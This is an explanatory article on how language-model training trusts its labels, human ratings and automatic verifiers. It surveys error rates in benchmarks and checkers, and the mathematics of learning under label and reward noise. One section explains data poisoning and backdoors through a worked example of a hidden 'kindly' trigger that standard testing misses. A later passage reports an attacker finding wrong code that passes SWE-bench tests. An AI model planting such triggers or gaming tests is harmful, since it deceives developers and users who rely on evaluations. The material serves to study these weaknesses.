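# When machine learning systems can trust training data and human feedback without independent checks

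## What does it mean for a learning system to take its inputs on trust?

Machine learning builds software that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text and some additional human teaching. In both cases, training adjusts the program until its output resembles the examples. Training treats the examples as true and ordinarily includes no step to test whether they are.

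Developers take an input on trust when they let it shape the model without checking it by some route other than the one it arrived by. They do this constantly, and much of the time nothing bad happens. It matters little when one careful person has put together a small collection and knows every item in it. It matters more for the systems companies now build, because most of what goes into them comes from sources the developers don't know well, such as web pages, hired raters, automatic scoring programs, and the output of earlier models.

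### How developers build a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather text, most of it from the public web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It receives the beginning of a passage and returns a probability for every possible next token, and the training program then nudges the parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_k$, training tries to make this sum small:

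$$-\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

The formula has no term for truth. A page with the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" raises the probability of "Sydney" by the same mechanism that lets accurate pages raise the probability of "Canberra". *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training on large amounts of untrusted data as common practice and points out that malicious people can easily edit the public web.

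A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to user requests, and the fine-tuning set contained about 13,000 such requests. Each answer serves as a label, the part of a training example that the system learns to reproduce. A false statement in a contractor's answer competes with far fewer other examples than the false statement about Sydney, which appeared among millions of other pages.

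Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes use of that. In the recipe of Ouyang and colleagues the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, for about 33,000 requests. The developers then fitted a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a score, $r$. They chose its parameters so that the scores would reproduce the rankings, on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

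$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Adding five points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the rankings determine only how answers compare with each other. A rater who gets two false answers still has to put one above the other, and the ranking doesn't show that both were false.

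In the last step, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the language model towards answers that score well. The program also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version, because the reward model is only an approximation and can be badly wrong about the answers of a model that has drifted far. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 requests in this step. No person judges the individual answers, but the contractors' earlier judgements reach the language model through the reward model.

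*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), covers variants such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and AI feedback, in which another language model replaces the raters. Both still rely on a person's or a model's judgement of which answer is better.

For some tasks, a program can judge the model's answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open language models. It works like RLHF, except that a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an answer earns a reward, replaces the reward model. For school arithmetic problems, their verifier compared the last number in the model's answer with the answer key and gave 10 points for a match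 and 0 otherwise. For requests with a formal constraint, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, they wrote a small checking program for each type of constraint. In programming, the usual verifier is a set of software tests. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

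RLVR removes the rater but still requires trust in whoever wrote the answer key. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) notes that the method's success depends on reliable signals and high-quality annotations. Even when the key is perfect, the rule for reading an answer can fail. If the rule takes the last number in a response, a model that gives the right total and then adds a remark containing another number would lose its reward. This is a false negative, a right answer that the verifier rejects. A false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward. The verifier would also reward a right total reached through bad reasoning.

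### What checking involves

A training example might pair the question "What is 17 × 24?" with the label 418. The ground truth is the correct answer that the label could be checked against, here 408. The source is whoever or whatever supplied the label, such as a hired worker, a website or another model.

Independent verification means checking the label by a route that does not rely on the source. Here a few seconds of arithmetic is enough. Seventeen twenties are 340 and seventeen fours are 68, which add up to 408, so the label of 418 is wrong. Asking the same worker "Are you sure?" would not count, since whatever caused the error may well cause it again. Finding 418 on a second website would not count either if that site had copied the first. Two sources that share an origin give only one piece of evidence, and on the web it is often hard to tell which pages do.

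Someone can check an input only if there is a ground truth and a way to find it that doesn't rely on the source. The multiplication has both, but many inputs lack at least one.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a developer buys 1,000 arithmetic questions with answers to train a small calculating program, and 100 of the answers are wrong. Whether that matters depends almost entirely on what caused the errors.

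In one version of the story the worker who typed the answers now and then hit the wrong key. This is random error: a mistake that does not depend on the content of the example or on what the learner does. The 100 wrong answers have nothing in common, so there is no rule in them to learn, while the other 900 all follow the rules of arithmetic. A program that picks up the common pattern can come out right nearly everywhere. (A program that memorises each answer separately will reproduce the typing mistakes, so even random error is harmless only for some learners.)

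In another version the worker never mistypes but does every calculation strictly from left to right, so that 2 + 3 × 4 comes out as 20 instead of 14. A hundred of the questions put a plus before a times, and the worker gets them all wrong. This is systematic error, a mistake that follows a pattern, so a learner can pick it up as if it were a rule. The program will do so because the data follow the pattern without exception. It will then get every question of that type wrong, and buying another 10,000 answers from the same worker would not help.

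The worker might instead want the program to fail on demand. He adds the word "kindly" to 100 questions and gives 0 as the answer to each. These are poisoned examples, meaning that somebody inserted or altered them on purpose to change what the model learns. The trained program answers ordinary questions correctly but answers 0 whenever a question contains "kindly". Behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input is called a backdoor. Souly and colleagues note that the usual ways of evaluating a model can miss a backdoor, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to type it.

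All three data sets are 10% wrong, so the error rate alone does not distinguish between them. On a new test of ordinary questions, the program that learned from the careless typist would score close to full marks, the one that learned from the left-to-right worker would get every question of one type wrong, and the one with the backdoor would look perfect.

The same three kinds occur in language model training. A tired rater may click the wrong button, a whole group of raters may favour answers that sound confident whether or not they are right, and a contractor may secretly be working for somebody else. Souly and colleagues raise this last possibility for fine-tuning data, but add that nobody has studied its practicality closely. The boundaries between the kinds are not always sharp. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways in which raters differ.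 Lapses of attention are random only if they fall evenly across answers, so a tired rater who misreads long answers more often than short ones introduces a systematic error.

Unlike the arithmetic questions, RLHF involves a search for high-scoring answers. Suppose a reward model scores 99 out of 100 answers accurately but overrates the other, a fluent falsehood, so much that it scores highest. The reward model is wrong about a randomly picked answer 1% of the time, but a system that writes all 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will return the falsehood every time. Reinforcement learning carries out a slower version of the same search. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons that people supplied and still mislead, because training moves the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates.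 The tolerable error rate therefore depends on how the developer uses the scores.

### Why nobody checks everything

Checking every input would be expensive but conceivable for the written answers and rankings used in fine-tuning, since they number in the tens of thousands. There is too much pretraining text to check it all.

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, for an experiment on poisoned documents, had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, at a standard ratio of 20 tokens for each parameter. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token of English corresponds to roughly three-quarters of a word, a rule of thumb that shifts with the language and with the way the text is cut up. For reading speed, 250 words a minute is a fair round number: Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and arrived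 at 238 for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. So:

- 260 billion tokens × 0.75 = 195 billion words
- 195 billion words ÷ 250 = 780 million minutes, or 13 million hours
- 13 million hours = about 1,480 years without sleep, or 6,500 years of eight-hour days at 250 days a year

A model with 13 billion parameters is small. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a model with 405 billion, the largest size Lambert and colleagues worked with, would train on about 8.1 trillion tokens. A person reading without sleep would need about 46,000 years to read them.

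A big enough company might be able to hire 6,500 readers for a year, at least for the smaller model, but checking what they read would take much longer. A reader who meets the sentence "The bridge opened in 1931" learns what the page claims but not whether it is true. Even if only one claim in every hundred words needed looking up, and each took five minutes, checking all 1.95 billion claims would take about 160 million hours, some twelve times the reading time. Many of the lookups would also lead back to other web pages in the same collection. Developers do use programs to filter the text, but then somebody has to trust or check the filter's decisions too.

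### Where checking is cheap and where it is hard

The effort needed to check an answer varies enormously with the type of question. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks are easy to train for, gives several examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

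Preparation can make answers easier to check. With an answer key, a competition maths problem takes almost no effort to mark, and with a thorough set of tests, a program takes a few seconds. Somebody has to write the key or the tests, but they do it once and can use the result for any number of answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on this. The method is limited because tests cover only the behaviour that their writer thought of. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) points out that some code may be fairly easy to write, while showing that it contains no security flaw can require a full audit or a formal proof.

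A long research answer is tedious to check. It may contain eighty claims, most of which someone could look up, and a judgement about which of them matter. Checking all eighty would take a day, and it still wouldn't reveal what the answer left out, which can also mislead.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by what is needed to settle them. A task is fully verifiable if the question alone determines the answer, as with 17 × 24, though the answer may still take a very long time to work out. A task is ideally verifiable if the answer also depends on context missing from the question, and a checker who has that context can determine the answer quickly. A task is unverifiable if disagreement would remain whatever information was added.

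Many of the judgements that RLHF collects fall at least partly into that last group. One reason is that sometimes only one person has access to the relevant fact. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* contrasts whether it will rain in your city tomorrow with whether you will feel discouraged tomorrow. You can insure yourself against the rain because a court can establish that it rained. A user's satisfaction with an answer is more like the discouragement, and the rater is usually not even the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to guess what the person who typed the request had wanted.

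In other cases, it is doubtful that a correct answer exists. When two raters disagree about which of two condolence letters is kinder, neither is necessarily wrong. Ouyang and colleagues take care to describe their procedure as fitting the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. A developer can ask more people to learn how widely a preference is shared, but that may not settle which letter is kinder.

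## How often are labels, ratings and automatic checks wrong?

To measure an error rate, someone has to take a sample of the data, find the right answers by another method and count the mismatches. Every published rate therefore depends on which examples the auditors sampled and what they accepted as the right answer. Published rates run from zero to more than 80%, partly because of those two choices.

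### Labels and ratings from people

The best-known count covers test sets, the examples that developers keep out of training and use to score the finished model. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten of the most widely used test sets of images, text and sound recordings. A program flagged suspicious labels. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or each one in a random sample where there were too many. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average across the ten sets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

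The error rate varied widely between the sets. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had 0.15% wrong labels, and QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million doodles, had about 10%. ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000, or 5.8%. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the examples that the program had not flagged. Most of the errors were systematic, since people are more likely to label a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player.

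Material that took more skill to produce doesn't obviously contain fewer errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, are wrong. It gives an error rate of about 20% for PRM800K, in which people rated the individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. One study it cites found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions about databases. These figures are second-hand, and the original audits did not all define errors the same way.

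In *VeRA* (2026), experts checked 2,299 mathematics problems and their answers, which a program had derived from existing problems by making them harder. Only 1,733 passed at the first attempt, so about a quarter failed. Another 454 passed after repairs. The experts also checked 220 fresh variants of competition problems and found no errors. For the 209 of these that the program had generated, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, at 95% confidence. The limit rises to 2.0% if variants that share an answer program count as one, which is the safer assumption because a single bug in that program would affect all of them.

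### Rule-based answer checkers

The simplest verifiers in RLVR match the model's final answer to an answer key by fixed rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried three popular checkers of this kind on answers to questions from four collections of mathematics problems. For the truth they relied on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which judged whether each answer matched the key. They compared its verdicts with human ones on 1,000 examples and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

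More than 99% of the answers that the three rule-based checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers. That figure fell to 78% on one of the harder collections, and one checker accepted just 47% of the right answers to general science questions. The rules can't cover every way of writing the same answer. A model may answer "3 hours" where the key has "180 minutes", or give an angle as 0.5π where the key has 90°.

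*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a widely used checker is wrong when it rejects an answer to a mathematics problem. A language model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and Xu and colleagues kept the 226,000 answers that were in the required format but that the checker had marked wrong. Two other language models then judged these answers again, and both agreed that 38.5% were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of those and found one mistake. The true share may well be higher, since the 38.5% leaves out any right answer that either model misjudged. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation.

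It is tempting to read 38.5% as the share of right answers that the checker rejects, but it is the share of rejections that were mistaken, which is a different quantity. Take a checker that rejects 10% of right answers and every wrong one:

- On 1,000 answers to easy questions, of which 900 are right, it rejects 90 right answers and 100 wrong ones. 47% of its rejections are mistakes.
- On 1,000 answers to hard questions, of which 200 are right, it rejects 20 right answers and 800 wrong ones. 2.4% of its rejections are mistakes.

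Huang and colleagues saw 14% of right answers rejected. Xu and colleagues' 38.5% doesn't contradict this, because the checker is equally good in both cases.

Huang and colleagues also tested a judge that accepted or rejected answers at random, using answers that one of the rule-based checkers had rejected. Of the answers this judge accepted, 17% were right, and because it chose at random, the share among all the rejected answers should be roughly the same. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent some of a checker's rejections to a small language model during training. The model overturned between 23% and 27% of them, though it makes mistakes of its own. Between a sixth and two-fifths of a rule-based checker's rejections in mathematics may therefore be wrong, depending on the checker, the questions and the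 model that writes the answers.

A checker's accuracy also depends on its settings. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that gave four configurations of common checkers the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. One configuration accepted 95.2% of them and another accepted 53.8%. The audit also found a rare false positive, in which a checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or larger.

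### Software tests

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected output. Tests often accept incorrect programs because they cover only the cases their writer thought of. According to Gupta and Joshi, models' pass rates on HumanEval fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold.

The same survey covers SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that many developers have used to compare models. Each problem asks the model to change the code of a real open-source project in response to a bug report or request, and the result is graded with tests the model cannot see. An automated attacker that could revise its attempts searched for changes that would pass the tests even though researchers knew they were wrong. It found one for 28.5% of the problems it tried.

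OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports mostly the opposite fault in the same benchmark. It describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each problem and another team confirmed any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details that the description did not mention. For example, one problem asked for a change to a diagram tool, but its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that a programmer could only have guessed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not ask for. Another 5.1% had other faults.

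The rate is high in large part because OpenAI picked the 138 problems that o3, one of its models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make a problem harder, so problems with such tests are overrepresented in this group. Few problems whose tests accept wrong solutions will be in it, because that fault makes a problem easier. The attacker was searching for that fault and found it. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500 problems would be flawed, or 16%. That is still a lot, given that three engineers independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set.

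Whether a test is too strict or too lenient seems to depend on who wrote it and why. OpenAI points out that programmers in real projects write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. Tests written by language models can be stricter still. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair a benchmark were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

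### Language models as judges

When a rule can't check an answer, developers can ask a language model whether it is right. A model can recognize that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer, but it also accepts more wrong answers than a rule-based checker does. The cleanest comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey uses MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

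Other judges do better, and a few tend toward the opposite error, rejecting right answers. One reward model for mathematics in the survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Huang and colleagues tested judges only on answers that a rule-based checker had already rejected, which are the hard cases. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters accepted 59% of the right answers in this set, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. The best judge trained specially for the task reached 86% and 90% on the same measures. The study used only small models because a judge must need little enough compute to run on every answer during training. GPT-4o is much larger, and its near-perfect agreement with people suggests that a good judge with the answer key makes few mistakes on ordinary answers.

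Answers in training aren't always ordinary, though. Researchers have given judges responses that contained only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. Gupta and Joshi report that, on average, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of these responses and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, accepted 80.6%. In another of their studies, a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A judge's error rate depends partly on the source of the answers, so a rate measured before training may not hold at the end of it.

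### Why the rates are hard to compare

A verifier's measured error rate can depend heavily on which cases auditors check. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tests voice agents, which are programs that handle phone calls, and uses an automatic verifier to decide whether each call succeeded. Auditors first checked 72 calls, with equal numbers of passes and failures from each of twelve systems, and found no wrong verdicts. They then checked 116 calls they already suspected and found that the verifier had wrongly failed 43 and wrongly passed one, an error rate of 38%. Only the first rate is much of a guide to typical calls, and even that sample favoured calls with doubtful evidence. OpenAI's 138 problems are more like the second sample.

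An average can also hide errors that are concentrated in one place. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures how well language models write checking programs. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. A developer could catch most of these errors by running each program once on a solution known to be right. The same number of errors spread across all the programs would be much harder to find.

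The measured error rate of a set of tests depends on how "wrong" is defined. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) covers 2,821 programs, written by a model in training, that had passed a benchmark's original tests but failed an extended set. Some of these failures didn't show that the program was wrong. Some of the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task didn't allow, and other programs had only followed a different convention or run out of time. The written criteria for "really wrong" went through four versions, and the share of the same 2,821 programs that met them fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and finally to 47.6%.

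Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used language models as the standard of truth, but two models may share a blind spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as a panel of judges, made such similar mistakes that they were equivalent to about two independent votes. Checking a sample by hand, as Huang's and Xu's groups both did, helps reduce this problem. Crowd workers can also make similar mistakes, since five workers who all consult the same chatbot provide something closer to one opinion.

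Careful people also disagree, and an audit may count their disagreement as error. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrong, 1,428 were clear errors, where most workers agreed on a different label. For another 597, most workers saw both the given label and the proposed one in the picture, so the given label was incomplete. For 293, most saw neither, and for the remaining 598 no answer had a majority. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 552 of the 725 labels counted as wrong had no majority. Some film reviews are ambivalent, and more checking can't settle whether they are positive or negative. The IMDB error rate is 2.9% if the cases without a majority count as errors and 0.7% if they don't.

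Experts also disagree about how many test items are faulty. OpenAI had advised other developers to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 longer programming tasks, but withdrew that advice after an audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A program flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two separate ways. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some faults were indisputable. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description specified one space where the hidden test required two. But engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a description is too vague, because that depends on how much a programmer should work out from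 the surrounding code. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

This problem is almost total for ratings of which answer is better, as with the two condolence letters. Auditors can measure how often two raters agree, or how often one rater gives the same answer twice, but neither figure is an error rate that can be compared with the others in this table.

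| Input or check | Rate | Direction of error | Method of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in ten test sets | At least 3.3% on average, from 0.15% to 10.1% | Wrong, incomplete or disputed label | Northcutt and colleagues: a program flagged suspects, five crowd workers judged each |
| Human ratings of solution steps (PRM800K) | About 20% | Not given | Second-hand, from Gupta and Joshi |
| Machine-made harder mathematics problems | 25% at first attempt | Faulty question or answer | *VeRA*: experts checked all 2,299 |
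| Rule-based checkers, mathematics | 14% of right answers rejected; under 1% of accepted answers wrong | Rejects too much | Huang and colleagues: GPT-4o as the standard, compared with people on 1,000 examples |
| Rejections by one rule-based checker | 38.5% of 226,000 mistaken | Rejects too much | Xu and colleagues: two language models had to agree, 200 cases read by hand |
| Model judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% of wrong answers accepted, 16.2% of right answers rejected | Mostly accepts too much | Second-hand, from Gupta and Joshi |
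| Programs that passed weak tests but failed extended ones | 47.6% to 68.8% of 2,821 really wrong | Accepts too much | *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*: written criteria, revised three times |
| Tests in SWE-bench Verified | At least 59.4% of 138 hard problems flawed | Mostly rejects too much | OpenAI: at least six engineers for each problem |
| Tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | 27.4% or 34.1% of 731 broken | Both | OpenAI: agents with a researcher, and five engineers for each flagged task |
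| Verifier of voice-agent calls | 0 of 72, or 44 of 116 suspected errors | Rejects too much | *VAmoS Part Deux*: auditors went through call records |

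## How much error can a learner absorb?

Many of the error rates that auditors have found are between 10% and 40%. Whether a learner can cope with such a rate depends mostly on the kind of error. Random mistakes in yes/no labels are the easiest case to analyse, and much of the analysis also applies to rewards.

### Random mistakes in labels

*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) sets out the standard model of random label noise. In a spam filter's training data, for example, each email starts with a correct label, which is then reversed with probability $\eta$, independently of the email's content and the other labels. The learner receives only the resulting labels and picks, from a set of candidate rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest of them. Angluin and Laird asked how many examples the learner needs before that rule will very probably classify nearly all new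 emails correctly.

Suppose two candidate rules are left, the true one and a slightly wrong one. Only emails they classify differently can distinguish them. With clean labels, all of those emails support the true rule. If noise reverses 20% of the labels, 80% of those emails support the true rule and 20% the wrong one, so the true rule's lead shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60. If noise reverses 40%, the lead is 20 points. In general, if noise reverses a fraction $\eta$ of the labels, the lead as a fraction is $1-2\eta$.

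Pollsters face the same problem when two candidates are close. The sample they need grows with the inverse square of the lead, so a lead one third as large takes nine times as many respondents. The number of examples the learner needs therefore grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

| Labels reversed | Lead of the true rule | Examples needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 points | 1.6 times |
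| 20% | 60 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40 points | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20 points | 25 times |
| 45% | 10 points | 100 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

A developer who could train the filter on 1,000 correctly labeled emails would need about 2,800 if 20% of the labels were wrong and 25,000 if 40% were. At 50%, a label is as likely to support the wrong rule as the true one, so more data doesn't help. Angluin and Laird assume only that the error rate is below one half. The learner doesn't need to be given the rate, since it can estimate it from the examples.

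*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives the full bound, up to a constant, as

$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,(1-2\eta)^2}$$

Here $d$ measures how flexible the learner's set of possible rules is, $\varepsilon$ is the share of new cases the learner may get wrong, and $\delta$ is the probability that it gets more than that share wrong. Noise multiplies the total number of labels needed. Having several workers label each example and using the majority answer requires slightly more labels in total than labeling more examples once each. *On Biased Random Walks, Corrupted Intervals, and Learning Under Adversarial Design* (2020) gives the same factor for noise in one of the simplest learning problems, finding a single cut-off on a scale.

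These are upper bounds for a learner that can search all its candidate rules. Angluin and Laird show that this search can take an impractical amount of computing, though they give a fast method for one important family of logical formulas. A neural network adjusts its parameters step by step instead of searching this way, so for modern systems the table suggests how the number of examples needed grows but does not predict the number itself.

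All of this assumes that the flips are independent of the content. The worker who calculates strictly from left to right breaks that assumption. His rule fits all of his labels, while the rules of arithmetic conflict with a tenth of them, so a learner that minimizes disagreements will pick his rule.

Whether label errors occur independently matters more than whether they are malicious. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a review chapter, shows that a learner needs no more examples under malicious label noise, where an adversary sets the affected labels, than under random flips. This can hold only if chance decides which labels the adversary can change. An adversary who could choose them could reverse every label of one type, which would have the same effect as the left-to-right worker.

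### Random mistakes in rewards

In RLVR the model writes several answers to the same question and the verifier gives each a reward, usually 1 or 0. Many developers then use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. An answer's reward therefore matters only relative to the other rewards in its group.

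A verifier has two error rates, the share of wrong answers it accepts (FP) and the share of right answers it rejects (FN). Youden's index combines them:

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$$

A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability $1-\text{FN}$ and a wrong answer with probability $\text{FP}$, so these are their average rewards. The difference between them is $J$. If a share $p$ of the group's answers is wrong, the group's average is $(1-\text{FN}) - Jp$, which puts a right answer $Jp$ above it and a wrong answer $J(1-p)$ below it. Verifier errors multiply both gaps by $J$, which is 1 for a perfect verifier. If both error rates equal $\eta$, then $J = 1-2\eta$, which is also the true rule's lead among the emails.

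In Gupta and Joshi's comparison on MATH-500, the rule-based checker has a $J$ of about 0.90 and the model judge a $J$ of 0.50.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. They followed the share $p$ of wrong answers to a single question and obtained

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -k\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $k$ is the size of the training steps and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

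- If $J$ is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and the model learns.
- If $J$ is 0, right and wrong answers earn the same on average and the model drifts.
- If $J$ is below 0, the verifier favours wrong answers, learning reverses, and accuracy falls towards zero.

In the first case, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. Their equations imply a larger slowdown late in training if the verifier rejects some right answers. The remaining errors then shrink in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, instead of $1/t^2$, so cutting them to a tenth takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many. A question that the model never answers correctly stays at $p = 1$, because there is no right answer to reward.

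To test the prediction, they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python programming problems and reversed the test results at random. They ran each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 new problems.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
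| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order is as predicted. Because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up. The fall at $J = -0.1$ is much steeper than the formula implies. They suggest that the failing model wrote longer and longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, adding false negatives.

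The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ because most of the model's early answers were wrong. On a question that the model gets right 13 times in 100, a verifier that rejects 70% of right answers accepts about 4 of the 100 answers, all of them right. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers accepts about 74, of which 13 are right. In the formula, $\sigma$ is more than twice as large for the second verifier (0.44 against 0.19), so the signal is less than half as strong. Rad and colleagues connect the result to the last stage of training, but their equations favour the second verifier at that stage, and these models were far from reaching it. For a model that is already right most of the time, false negatives might well be the more harmful error.

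Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, as in RLHF. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller $J$ moves that point closer to the original model. With the penalty, even random noise can lower the final accuracy, and more training won't restore it.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, it is possible to undo the errors on average. Cai and colleagues start from the average reward under noise. It is $J + \text{FP}$ for a right answer and FP for a wrong one. Subtracting FP and dividing by $J$ turns these into 1 and 0:

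$$\text{corrected reward} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{FP}}{1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}}$$

Take a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so that $J = 0.7$.

- An accepted answer now scores (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = 1.286, and a rejected one (0 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7 = −0.143.
- The verifier accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, so its average score is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.
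- It accepts a right answer 80% of the time, so its average score is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1.

The scores now have the same averages as a perfect verifier's, but each score is still just as unreliable. If both error rates were 45%, the formula would give 5.5 to an accepted answer and −4.5 to a rejected one. The averages would still be 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, but the scores would vary so widely that it would take a great many answers to get close to those averages.

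Replacing 1 and 0 with 1.286 and −0.143 only stretches and shifts the scale, so GRPO would cancel the correction when it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after that step. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate, which seems fair as long as the error rates are the same for every answer.

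The second method of Cai and colleagues needs only the false negative rate (FN). Accepted answers get a weight of FN, here 0.2, and rejected answers get FN − 1, here −0.8. The average weight is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for a wrong one. On average, training pushes down wrong answers with strength $J$ and doesn't push right ones either way. The false negative rate is easier to estimate than the false positive rate, because a developer can send a random sample of the rejections to a second verifier during training.

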